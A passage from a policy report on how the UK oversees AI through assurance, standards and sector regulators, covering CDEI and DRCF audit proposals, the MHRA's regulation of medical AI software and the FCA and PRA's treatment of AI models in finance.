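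ISO and the IEC published the management standard two years later as ISO/IEC 42001. Agreeing on how to measure bias was bound to be harder, because measures of fairness can conflict.

### Who was supposed to do what

CDEI gave the government the modest role of shaping the market and bringing people together. It offered two reasons a government might hold back from writing specific rules. Ministers who acted too early might set standards too low or follow popular sentiment, and some questions, such as parts of what counts as fair, might not be for the state to decide. CDEI accepted that a lack of specific rules would frustrate regulators, who may need them to enforce anything.

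Regulators would turn their legal concerns into checkable requirements, and decide when to inspect a system themselves and when to rely on an outside auditor. Using auditors would let them reserve their own staff for risky, contentious or new uses of AI. Standards bodies would bring industry and academics together to agree on technical documents.

Professional bodies and UKAS would work out how to check those providing AI assurance. In accountancy, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) accredits audit firms, and individual auditors can be chartered accountants. CDEI thought AI assurance might eventually have both, but that accrediting particular certification schemes was a more practical start. Accrediting a scheme requires one agreed standard, whereas accrediting a whole firm requires agreement about good practice across many kinds of audit.

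CDEI promised an accreditation forum whose members would include UKAS, ICAEW, the Financial Reporting Council (which regulates auditors) and BCS (the professional body for computing). The forum would develop options, and CDEI said it was too early to tell which model would suit AI. The question was still open when the government returned to it in its 2025 roadmap.

CDEI acknowledged that even a mature assurance system would not always work. It cited Volkswagen, which programmed cars to produce false emissions figures in tests, and the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before 2008. It argued that central regulators alone would have too few people to do the checking, and that self-assessments by developers would give people little reason to trust the results.

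The comparison with older professions drew criticism from within the new industry. Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, objected that accounting and cyber security have established rules and cover a much narrower field. AI also changes quickly, so a standard could be out of date soon after a committee finishes it. They added that until accreditation exists, an AI auditor in effect vouches for the system and takes on the risk if it fails. They all worked at Holistic AI, a London company that sells AI assurance, so they had a commercial interest in sharing that risk, but the problem would discourage any careful auditor.

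A more important difference between accounting and AI is that the law requires larger companies to have their accounts audited, so accountants do not have to persuade each client that an audit is worth buying. CDEI borrowed the accounting profession's structure but left out the legal duty that gives accountants much of their work.

### The Standards Hub, the portfolio and the guide

The most lasting product of this period is probably the AI Standards Hub. The government announced it in January 2022 and chose the Alan Turing Institute to lead it, as Barrance and colleagues recount, with BSI and NPL as partners. The Hub runs a searchable online library of standards, offers training and events, and helps British organisations take part in the international committees that write standards, though it does not write any itself. Its help is particularly useful to small firms, which may not know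 that a relevant committee exists.

Next, in June 2023, CDEI published a "portfolio" of assurance techniques, a collection of case studies in which organisations describe how they checked a real AI system. Lewis Silkin's *UK government adopts pro-innovation regulatory approach in new AI white paper* (2023), a law firm's summary, had listed the portfolio among the tools the government planned for that spring. The government does not endorse the techniques or the companies. A council could therefore use it to learn what a bias audit involves, but not to find out which auditors are good, so the portfolio did little to reduce adverse selection.

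In February 2024 DSIT published a guide to AI assurance for organisations new to the subject. The guide imposed no duties on them. In the same month CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team within DSIT. It kept its work on assurance, but its new name placed more emphasis on getting organisations to use AI.

### What four regulators thought they could do

While CDEI was encouraging auditors, some regulators were considering how they might use them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), formed in July 2020, brings together the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and Ofcom, which regulates communications. It has no legal powers of its own. In April 2022 it published a discussion paper, *Auditing algorithms*, which drew on 14 interviews and two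 workshops.

The four regulators distinguished three kinds of audit, which would look like this for the housing software:

- A governance audit examines policies and records. The auditor might ask whether housing officers can overrule a score, and how often they do.
- An empirical audit studies what goes in and what comes out. The auditor might submit invented applications and compare the scores, without ever opening the software.
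- A technical audit looks inside, at the training data, the code and the goal the developers trained the system to pursue.

An empirical audit needs the least cooperation from the vendor. It can show that something is wrong, but usually not why. The DRCF therefore suggested that a regulator could start with an empirical audit and go on to a technical audit if it found a problem.

The people the DRCF interviewed said the audit market was working badly. Outside tightly regulated fields such as health and aviation, auditors could start work without proving their competence, and some interviewees feared a "wild west". Clients could also narrow an audit until it missed the main concern. HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job candidates, hired an outside firm to audit it. According to the published account, the audit found no bias, but the two companies had reportedly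 agreed to examine only one use of the software, leaving out the assessments that analysed candidates' faces.

Auditors whom companies had not invited faced other obstacles. In 2020 Facebook threatened legal action against New York University researchers who studied political disinformation on its platform, and it disabled their accounts the next year. When an audit found harm, the people affected often had no clear way to seek a remedy.

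The DRCF also noted that an audit can quickly go out of date. Companies retrain some models weekly or even daily, and each retraining can introduce new biases.

The DRCF put forward six roles that some regulators might take on.

| Possible role for a regulator | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how an outside audit could help show compliance | Firms know what evidence to produce, and more of them buy audits | Courts sometimes have the final say on compliance |
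| Issue guidance on how auditors should work and report | One audit might satisfy several regulators | Guidance may be too general, or too slow to adapt to new harms |
| Help standards bodies turn legal duties into testable criteria | Auditors know what to test | Some duties do not reduce to a test |
| Set up a secure channel for reporting harms | Regulators see problems earlier | The information may be poor |
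| Accredit auditors | Regulators need fewer audits of their own | Without openness about results, accountability may suffer |
| Expand "sandboxes", which are supervised trials of new products | Firms find problems before launch | Firms may have to apply to several regulators |

Elsewhere in the paper, the DRCF went further than this list, suggesting that regulators could consider compulsory outside audits for higher-risk systems and, where their powers allowed, could stop an organisation from using a system until it had fixed the harm. The DRCF made clear that these suggestions were not policy.

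The DRCF also acknowledged that a regulator relying on private auditors can cover many more systems but loses some control over how well the work is done. It thought outside audits might be better as an addition to a regulator's own inspections than as a replacement. This view is more cautious than CDEI's. The experience of Gujarat's pollution regulator, whose licensed private auditors invented readings, supports it.

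The DRCF received 31 responses and reported general support for clearer guidance, help with standards, and sandboxes. Many respondents opposed the reporting channel because they feared leaks of commercial secrets. Some thought people would not trust audits without accreditation, while others warned that accreditation would cost regulators and audit firms too much. The respondents included companies that could face audits, such as Meta and Microsoft, and firms that could sell them, such as Deloitte, as well as the consumer group Which? and the Trades Union Congress.

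One respondent questioned what incentive firms would have to commission audits without regulatory oversight, which is an argument for a stronger state role. Another pointed out that a company could pass a fixed test by adjusting its choice of data, so the state would need to take care in how it carried out that role.

The DRCF also cited sustainability reporting, which is a useful comparison for CDEI's five-year target. By 2020, 96% of the world's 250 largest companies published sustainability reports, mostly without any legal duty to do so, but this had taken more than 20 years. The DRCF concluded that industry self-governance would probably suit only lower-risk systems, and that it could be slow to develop even for those.

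### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the government published DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, or formal statement of its intentions. It contained five principles for regulators to apply, which the law firm Pinsent Masons lists in a later account, *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*. For the housing software, they might mean the following.

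- Safety, security and robustness: the software works reliably and resists tampering.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: applicants can find out that software scored them, and broadly why they got the score they did.
- Fairness: the software does not discriminate unlawfully.
- Accountability and governance: an identifiable organisation answers for the results.
- Contestability and redress: an applicant can challenge a score and get a mistake put right.

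The government planned no new AI legislation and no new regulator, as Inside Privacy's *UK government adopts a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* reported at the time. Existing regulators would issue guidance on what the principles meant in their own fields. EU Law Analysis (2023), a legal blog, noted that the government might later place a statutory duty on regulators, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows".

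Until then the principles had no legal force of their own. A company that ignored "fairness" could face legal consequences only if it also broke an existing law, such as the Equality Act. In January 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons still described AI as subject to a range of separate laws, with no overall framework.

Assurance and technical standards were supposed to help put the broad principles into practice. According to Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, the government thought regulators should encourage companies to adopt technical standards, and might need to explain how audits or impact assessments could demonstrate accountability. If a regulator required fairness, for example, a standard could define how to measure bias and an auditor could report the result, but the regulator would still have to decide how much bias was acceptable.

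This reliance on standards also helps to explain why the government paid attention to international committees. As the DRCF had noted, World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards unless these would be "ineffective or inappropriate". If Britain ever made an AI standard compulsory, it might have to start from ISO's text. It would then be more useful to influence that text early, which the Standards Hub helps British organisations to do, than to draft a national standard later.

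Here are the answers to the report's five questions for the whole approach:

- Who writes the standard? Mostly international committees, with regulators adding guidance for their own fields.
- Who checks against it? The company itself, or a private auditor if the company or its customer wants one.
- Who checks the checkers? UKAS, but only for certifiers that apply for accreditation. Most other AI auditors had no equivalent.
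- Who pays? Mainly the companies that make or buy AI, while the government paid for guidance and supported the Hub.
- What happens to those who ignore it? Nothing, unless they break an existing law or lose a customer.

### Why let existing regulators lead?

Existing regulators know what goes wrong in their own industries. CDEI observed that a medical device containing AI needs much stricter checks than a chatbot that recommends things to watch. Even within healthcare, software that helps diagnose patients can fail in different ways from software that controls a device. A single AI regulator would have to learn all of this or hire people away from the existing regulators.

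Existing regulators also have powers they can use immediately. According to the DRCF, the CMA can demand data and code from businesses and compel people to attend interviews, while the ICO can carry out tests on a company's premises. Some had already used such powers on AI. In 2021 the ICO and its Australian counterpart investigated Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, over suspected breaches of data protection law. A new regulator would need an act of Parliament, a budget and probably several years of recruitment before it could use similar powers.

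Existing law also makes somebody responsible. A bank has the same duty to treat a loan applicant fairly whether a clerk or an algorithm makes the decision. A separate AI law could add a second set of duties for the same conduct, and lawyers would argue over which applied. It might also encourage companies to describe their products as ordinary software to avoid it.

These arguments are good for products that clearly belong to one industry and have a well-equipped regulator, but weaker for a system like the housing software. The ICO could examine how the software uses personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could look into discrimination. But neither body is responsible for checking whether the rankings follow the council's allocation policy or whether the software is accurate. *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023) singled out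 the public sector as the area where the government's plan was least adequate. Gaps there are especially serious because an applicant for social housing cannot switch to another council.

Where several regulators do have a claim, they may ask for different things. CDEI's example arises in almost any bias audit. Good privacy practice is to collect as little personal data as possible, but an auditor checking whether software treats ethnic groups equally may need to know applicants' ethnicity. A vendor could reasonably worry that satisfying one regulator will displease another. In their replies to the DRCF, several organisations asked for help understanding their duties, and more than one wanted joint guidance where regulators' rules overlapped or conflicted. The DRCF exists partly to provide such coordination, but it cannot overrule its members, and they do not include the Equality and Human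 Rights Commission, which has an obvious interest in biased software.

Regulators' skills and budgets also vary widely. Financial regulators have dealt with the risks of mathematical models for years, whereas CDEI found that others had little capacity or expertise even though AI was already in use in their fields. So the protection people get could depend on which industry is using AI on them. A central pool of experts could help without requiring a central regulator.

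General-purpose models are the hardest case. CDEI wrote its roadmap a year before ChatGPT appeared, and most of its examples were systems with a single purpose. A hospital, a bank and a council may now all use products built on the same model. Suppose that model has a hidden tendency to write less favourably about people with certain names. Three regulators might each find a small oddity in one product, but none of them would be responsible for the model itself, and its developer might be outside Britain.

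The DRCF suggested that companies in a supply chain could use contracts to settle who audits what. That could work between two large businesses, but a council that spends a few thousand pounds a year is unlikely to get audit rights over a leading AI developer. The government set up AISI in 2023 to test the most advanced models but gave it no legal power to demand access, and later shelved a planned AI bill.

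I think the objections call for different remedies. Joint guidance could remove many of the inconsistent demands, and money could improve regulators' skills, so neither problem is a strong reason to replace them. The gaps would remain, because even a medicines regulator that does its job well will not check housing software or a general-purpose model as a whole. A new body, or an existing one with a wider remit, has to take on those jobs.

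### A central body to speed things up

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, described the existing approach as a strength. Matt Clifford, the technology entrepreneur and government adviser who wrote it, still suggested a more central system because regulators might be too cautious. He wanted the government to pay for regulators to improve their AI skills, some of which needed urgent attention. He also wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled innovation and growth through AI, including how long it took to make licensing decisions.

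Clifford proposed "more radical changes" if regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation on the scale the government wanted. The government could create a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license pilot projects, overriding the rules of individual sectors. It would also take on liability for the risks. For example, if existing rules barred a delivery drone from flying, its maker might get a licence to fly it in a limited trial, and the central body would be liable if it hurt someone. Clifford suggested trying this on a small scale first.

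Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, saw a conflict between the plan and regulators' duty to protect people, because a regulator that put people's rights ahead of innovation could be "sidelined and overridden". The risk is real, since a regulator may give way in advance if it knows a rival body can overrule it. The liability rule is a partial safeguard because a body that must pay for accidents has some reason to prevent them. But compensation would not undo a serious injury, and it would presumably come from public money.

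Such a central body would not have filled the gaps described above, because it was meant to let more products through and the proposal did not task it with checking systems that no regulator covered. Clifford's other suggestions did more for assurance. He called for significant investment in new assurance tools, and for the government to back tools that test whether AI systems work as their makers claim. In 2021 CDEI had expected the market to supply most of these tools.

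The government agreed to 47 of Clifford's 50 recommendations, according to Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, and accepted others in part or was already consulting on them. It later proposed its own AI sandboxes in *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, citing the FCA's sandbox for financial technology, which opened in 2016. Sandboxes let regulators examine a product closely during its trial, when it has few users and the company has a strong incentive to cooperate. If the company retrains its model after leaving the sandbox, somebody would still need to check the new version.

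## Medicine: a regulator with power to keep products off the market

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can keep medical AI products off the market, a power over AI that few other British regulators have. A company that wants to sell a medical device in Britain must first show that the device meets legal requirements on safety and performance, and the MHRA can later order an unsafe device off the market. Software counts as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, so these rules already cover much of the AI that diagnoses patients or guides treatment. Even so, a surprising amount of medical AI reaches patients without an outside check.

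### How software becomes a medical device

The law classifies a product by what its maker intends it to do, as shown by its label, instructions and advertising. Software intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease is a medical device.

Similar AI products can fall on either side of the line between medical devices and other software. TORTUS, which is already on the market, listens to medical consultations and uses a large language model to help with the clinician's notes. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. But software that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review can fall outside device law, according to recent MHRA guidance quoted in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared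 responsibility*, an article on the health technology news site HTN.

If a note-taker of that kind also suggested diagnoses, it would probably become a device, and one that was already a device might move up a class. But a plain note-taker can also cause harm. If it writes "no penicillin allergy" when the patient reported one, a busy doctor may miss the mistake and the next doctor will rely on the note. For products outside device law, the MHRA advises users to consider for themselves what they need to deploy them safely.

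### Who checks before the first sale

The UK government's *Medical devices regulations* puts standard hearing aids in Class IIa, ventilators in Class IIb and pacemakers in Class III. Class I covers simpler devices, such as wheelchairs. The maker of a typical Class I device assesses its own product, declares that it complies and registers it with the MHRA. For the higher classes, the maker needs a certificate from an approved body, usually a private company that the MHRA has designated to assess devices.

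Software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays would normally be at least Class IIa, because it contributes directly to a diagnosis. It would reach the market like this:

1. The maker defines the intended purpose, for instance to flag suspicious shadows on adults' X-rays for a radiologist to review.
2. It lists what could go wrong, such as a missed tumour, and gathers clinical evidence that the software performs well enough.
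3. An approved body audits the company and examines the evidence. If it refuses a certificate, the maker cannot lawfully sell the product.
4. The maker registers the product with the MHRA and starts selling it.
5. It monitors the product in use, reports serious incidents to the MHRA, and goes back to the approved body before making a significant change.

The maker of TORTUS could go straight from its own evidence to registration. The five questions therefore have different answers for the two products.

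| Question | Class I software, such as TORTUS | Software in a higher class, such as the X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The law sets general requirements, and standards bodies add technical detail | The same |
| Who checks against it? | The maker | The maker, then an approved body |
| Who checks the checkers? | Nobody routinely, though the MHRA can investigate | The MHRA, which designates and monitors approved bodies |
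| Who pays? | The maker | The maker, including the approved body's fees |
| What happens to those who ignore it? | The MHRA can order the product off the market, and the maker may face prosecution | The same |

The maker chooses and pays its approved body, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The main protection against lenient approvals is the MHRA's supervision, which depends on the agency having enough staff to examine the approved bodies' work closely.

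The risk class matters even more. HTN reports that many makers of AI products declare them Class I, which leaves regulators with limited understanding of the risks and benefits. British classification rules largely come from a 1993 European directive written mostly for physical equipment. In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would bring British device law much closer to current EU law, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* explains. If the final version follows the EU's rules on software, many products that makers now approve themselves will need an outside assessment.

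For most devices, though, the decisive check already happens under European law. About 90% of devices on the market in Great Britain rely on the CE mark, which shows compliance with EU rules, according to Jones Day's *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation on Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026). In February 2026 the MHRA proposed recognising the mark indefinitely, which would spare companies a second assessment and make shortages less likely. But if it does so, a British rule on AI would stop few products before sale unless it also applied to those with a CE mark.

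### BS 30440, a private standard beside the law

Device law requires evidence of safety and performance but includes little detail on how to test a machine-learning system. BSI published BS 30440 in 2023 to fill in some of this detail. It describes the evidence a healthcare AI product should have at each stage, from the idea through development, validation and deployment to monitoring. Its criteria cover clinical performance, benefit to patients, how well the product fits into a clinic's work, and whether it serves different groups fairly. BS 30440 applies to the product itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI.

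BS 30440 is voluntary. Under British law, if a maker follows a "designated standard", regulators presume that its product meets the matching legal requirement, but BS 30440 appears not to be designated. An X-ray reader could therefore meet every clause of BS 30440 and still need an approved body's certificate, or get that certificate without using the standard. The maker can still include the evidence it gathered for BS 30440 in the file that the approved body examines.

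BS 30440 could be most useful for products that face the fewest legal requirements. A hospital choosing between two AI note-taking tools could ask both makers for an independent audit against the standard, even though neither would need one to sell its product. The hospital should then check who did the audit. BSI, which publishes the standard, is also an approved body for medical devices, so it has commercial as well as public reasons to want makers to gather this kind of evidence.

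### What the AI Airlock tested

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's sandbox, where companies and the regulator test AI devices against existing rules to see where the rules fail. Taking part does not mean a device is approved. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

The products chosen for the pilot included Lenus Stratify, which predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get much worse, and a Philips tool that helps radiologists write reports. They pose different problems. A tool that writes text can describe something that is not in the scan, and a doctor who sees a high risk score needs some idea of why it is high. One lesson of the pilot, according to the trade publication Hospital Management, was that these products need continued monitoring after launch for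 changes in performance and for users who rely on them too much.

Explanations may not solve the second problem. Respondents to a later call for evidence on AI in healthcare generally agreed that a system is safer if its users understand it. That is a plausible opinion rather than a test result, and a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. An accurate statement of how uncertain the software's answer is might help a doctor more.

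Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including software for clinical note-taking (MHRA, *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). The participants included TORTUS, the online health company Numan, and Panakeia, which uses AI to analyse images of cancer tissue. Some tests used old patient records with identities removed, or artificial data. Others took place in clinics without affecting anyone's care (NHS, *Building on the spirit of exploration*).

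According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the agency helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but the companies ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves. This is a reasonable way to find where the rules do not fit the technology, but it provides much weaker evidence that any particular product is safe.

The lawyer Rory Trust summarises the findings of Phase 2 in *What future UK regulation of AI in healthcare looks like now*. Four of those findings matter most here.

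Companies want to improve their software without a new assessment each time. Phase 2 supported "predetermined change control plans", in which the maker sets out in advance what it may change and how it will test each change. The maker of the X-ray reader might get permission to retrain it every three months, as long as each new version performs about as well as the last on a fixed set of images. But if the plan let each version miss 0.5 percentage points more tumours than the one before, ten updates could raise the miss rate by 5 points without breaking the rule. The plan should also compare each version with the original. Phase 2 recommended clear guidance on what these plans should contain.

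A clinician who reviews the software's output may become less careful after months of good results. Suppose, using invented figures, that a note-taker makes a serious mistake in 2% of notes and doctors catch 90% of the mistakes. Then 0.2% of notes go into the record with a serious mistake. If the doctors relax and catch only half, the figure rises to 1%, although the software has not changed. This is awkward for the MHRA, which leaves some note-takers outside device law partly because a clinician reviews their output.

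**Changes of purpose.** Software built on a language model can often do more than its maker planned. A doctor might start asking the note-taker which drug to prescribe, a medical use that nobody had assessed. Phase 2 called for guidance on handling such changes as products evolve.

Performance measures should be meaningful to clinicians and able to reveal a real change. Suppose the X-ray reader normally misses 5% of lung cancers, and a faulty update raises this to 8%. A hospital that sees 100 of these cancers a year would expect eight misses instead of five. But the old version would also miss eight or more in about one year in eight by chance, so the hospital could not tell whether the update was at fault. Fifty such hospitals together would expect 400 misses instead of 250, far too large a difference to be chance.

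### Why incident reports miss some errors

The fifty-hospital example shows why the MHRA cannot depend on individual hospitals to notice a problem. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring their devices, and patients and staff can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. These measures work well when a pacemaker stops, because the failure is obvious. But when software that reads X-rays misses a tumour, the patient may not learn about the cancer until a year later, and it may not occur to anyone to blame the software.

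ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, made a similar point in its evidence to the MHRA. It argued that regulators need performance data as well as incident reports, because harm from software is usually indirect and rarely leaves a "smoking gun". It also called enforcement against self-declared products "especially low-visibility". Trade associations do not often ask for more enforcement, but ABHI's members lose business if careless rivals can ignore the rules.

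### The National Commission and the government's response

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to the technology trade association techUK, and HTN reports that 73% of respondents did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. People with complaints are more likely to answer a call for evidence, so the 73% figure is not a reliable measure of opinion across the health service.

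The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) and HTN's article describe the main ones:

- The MHRA should introduce staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new product would start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through its results.
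- Makers should monitor AI devices throughout their working life and report on performance more regularly.
- The MHRA should reform the classification system, because some products that makers now declare Class I may need more oversight before anyone uses them.
- Makers that break the law should face fines.
- The public should be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including incidents.
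- Contracts between makers and healthcare providers should state which risks each side controls.

Staged authorisation is probably the boldest of these. It would produce evidence from real patients, which the Airlock's tests mostly could not. But the first patients would face more uncertainty than later ones, and a hospital that had reorganised its work around a product might resist giving it up. The scheme would protect people only if the MHRA was willing to refuse full authorisation to a popular product.

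On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, but most of what it announced was a plan for further work (MHRA, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026).

| Subject | Position set out on 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Phase 3 of the AI Airlock, on monitoring devices in use | Applications opened that day, with the first companies to be chosen in November |
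| Managing changes to AI devices | Draft guidance promised by December 2026 |
| Which products count as devices, and in which class | Consultation promised for 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | The government will explore it |
| Timetable and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | Promised by spring 2027 |

Only the Airlock was already under way. Alastair Denniston, the eye doctor who chaired the Commission, called Phase 3 "an early sign of that shift in practice" in Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). That description is fair, but the Airlock involves only a handful of volunteers. Makers of self-declared software will not face new duties until the government changes the law or the MHRA reclassifies their products.

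### Why sector regulation works better here than elsewhere

A company that makes software for reading X-rays has to pay for clinical evidence because it cannot sell the product without it. CDEI's plan for an assurance market depended on persuading buyers to ask for evidence, which is much harder. Medicine also has ways to check a diagnosis later. A biopsy can confirm that a shadow was a tumour, so a second team can repeat a test of the software and compare its answers with the biopsy results. No equivalent test can show whether a housing applicant deserved a higher score.

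These advantages mostly disappear when a company does not describe its product as medical. Someone can show a general-purpose chatbot a photograph of a mole and ask whether it looks like cancer. If the company behind the chatbot does not intend it for diagnosis, device law will probably not apply, however many people use it that way. A small company that openly sold an app for this purpose would face a heavier legal burden, because it would need clinical evidence and probably a certificate.

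The planned reforms help only a little. The MHRA's *Software as a medical device* says the government intends to define software as instructions that process input data and create output data, but this does not establish when software becomes a medical device. The MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations* describes another planned rule, which would require makers' claims to match their stated intended purpose. That would catch a company that advertised its chatbot as a doctor despite stating a non-medical purpose, but not one that made no medical claims.

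The MHRA could instead look at how people foreseeably use a product. But people also look up symptoms in search engines and encyclopaedias, so this test would need a limit. It could, for example, cover only systems that give people advice about their own case and have very large numbers of users. Even then, a medicines regulator would be judging one use of a model that also writes emails and computer code, and it would have little say over how the developer changed the model.

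Funding is another difficulty. The Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises the government on new technology, recommended a long-term funding commitment for the MHRA's work on AI. The government accepted this only "in principle", according to its paper *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. The AI Airlock has since received funding of £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026). That might pay for about a dozen specialists, but it would cover little of the work if the MHRA also had to review thousands of self-declared products and read continuous performance data from the rest.

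Hospitals and doctors' surgeries will have to do much of the monitoring, and the MHRA does not run them. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, said in the company's experience an AI product's performance can change once in routine use. Newton's Tree sells monitoring, so it has an interest in saying this, but the Airlock's pilot led to a similar conclusion. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that carried out research for the Commission, thought the "real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to do the work.

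A surgery with five doctors cannot run a statistical comparison of software versions. Its contract could require the maker to supply error figures, but the maker would then be assessing its own product. The NHS could instead collect results from many sites and compare them centrally, which would also provide enough data for the comparison. This would need funding, and hospitals would have to record which version of the software they used for each patient.

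## Finance: regulators who apply existing duties to AI

A bank generally needs no approval before it uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, whereas a company that makes software for reading X-rays usually needs a certificate before it can sell the product. The bank and its managers must still answer for what the model does. Two regulators enforce this, and neither has written a standard for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers to keep them financially sound.

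### Why there is no AI standard for banks

The FCA relies mainly on two sets of rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm, so if a bank's chatbot misleads customers about overdraft charges, the FCA can identify the executive responsible. It can fine or ban an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

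In late 2025 the FCA told MPs on the Treasury Committee that it would stay "technology-neutral", according to *AI regulation in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. One reason is that rules about results do not need rewriting each time the technology changes. Another is political, as the prime minister had written to regulators about growth, and the FCA (2026) says it replied that it would avoid additional regulations for AI.

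Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported that banks and insurers at PRA roundtables in late 2025 saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. But firms rarely ask for more rules, so their view is weak evidence that existing rules protect customers well.

The drawback is that a duty to deliver "good outcomes" does not specify a test, so each bank has to choose what to measure and how much error to accept. Equality law sets some limits, but within them a private company decides what is fair, and outsiders may never see how it reached that decision.

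### Five principles and one credit-scoring model

The PRA has gone into more detail than the FCA. Its supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, sets out how banks should manage the risk that their models are wrong or that staff misuse them. KYE Protocol's *PRA SS1/23 — Model Risk Management Principles for Banks*, a software vendor's summary, lists the statement's five principles and notes that they cover AI models.

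Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default. The bank earns £500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £6,000 on a default, so lending is profitable while the chance of default is below about 7.7%. (These figures are invented.) The principles might work like this:

1. **Identification and classification.** The bank enters the model in a complete inventory, with its purpose, owner and current version. A model that decides thousands of loans gets a high risk rating, and so closer checks than one that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch.
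2. **Governance.** The board takes responsibility for how the bank manages its models, and a named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework.
3. **Development and use.** The developers record which past loans they used and what they assumed, and test the model before staff rely on it.
4. **Independent validation.** People who did not build the model try it on loans the developers never used. They find that self-employed applicants whom the model gave a 5% chance of default actually defaulted 9% of the time. The bank expected to make £175 on each of these loans but would lose £85.
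5. **Limits and adjustments.** Until the developers fix the fault, the bank can stop using the model for self-employed applicants, or multiply their estimated risk by 1.8. With the adjustment, a self-employed applicant would need an original estimate below about 4.3% to get a loan.

The bank also has to monitor the model in use. Among 1,000 borrowers with an estimated default risk of 4%, it should expect about 40 defaults. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 55, so 60 would be a good reason to investigate. Defaults can take a year or more to appear, so the bank would also watch for early signs, such as missed first payments or a change in who is applying.

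This is self-assessment, because the validators usually work for the bank. But a bank that underestimates the risk of default loses its own money, whereas the polluting plants in Gujarat that paid for their own audits gained from falsely low readings.

That incentive is much weaker when the model overestimates the risk for some group, because the bank turns away good customers and never learns that they would have repaid. The bank loses £500 of profit on each, and the applicant may be unable to replace a broken boiler or refinance a more expensive debt. The bank could check for this mistake by lending to a random sample of applicants whose predicted risk is just above the cut-off. If 10% of them defaulted, 200 such loans would cost it about £30,000. A bank that cared only about its own balance sheet might well not run this check, so protection for these applicants depends more on the FCA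 and equality law than on the PRA's principles.

The principles also leave out many lenders. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), which announced the final policy, limits them to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A guest post for the banking trade association, UK Finance's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23*, reports that Bank of England officials confirmed to its author that the principles apply to more than capital calculations at those firms. So they cover a credit-scoring model at a big bank with this permission, but not an identical model at a small lender without it.

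The PRA writes broad principles, and the large bank turns them into tests. The bank's validators do the checking, and PRA supervisors check the bank. The bank pays for its own validation and contributes to the regulators' costs through fees. SS1/23 contains expectations, not rules, so a bank that falls short does not automatically break the law. But PRA supervisors can still put pressure on it, for example by requiring it to hold more capital.

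### AI Live Testing

The FCA also helps firms try out AI with real customers and in real markets. Its AI Live Testing service is for projects that are nearly ready to launch, and its separate "Supercharged Sandbox" is for earlier experiments. Some firms build a promising proof of concept and then do not dare to use it, a problem that the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) calls "POC paralysis".

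The first group, which started in October 2025, included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the pensions company Scottish Widows, along with smaller firms such as Gain Credit and Snorkl. A second group of eight began testing in April 2026, including Barclays, UBS, the credit reference agency Experian and, for a second time, Scottish Widows. Its projects include support for people choosing investments, AI agents that make payments, and systems for detecting money laundering.

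Participants work with FCA staff and Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* sets out three phases: discovery, validation of the firm's testing framework, and testing of the AI system. The FCA wanted to explore methods such as "output-driven validation", according to *FS25/5* (2025), its summary of responses to the proposal. A tester using this method would judge a system by what it produces, for instance by sending a debt-advice chatbot hundreds of questions from invented customers and checking the answers.

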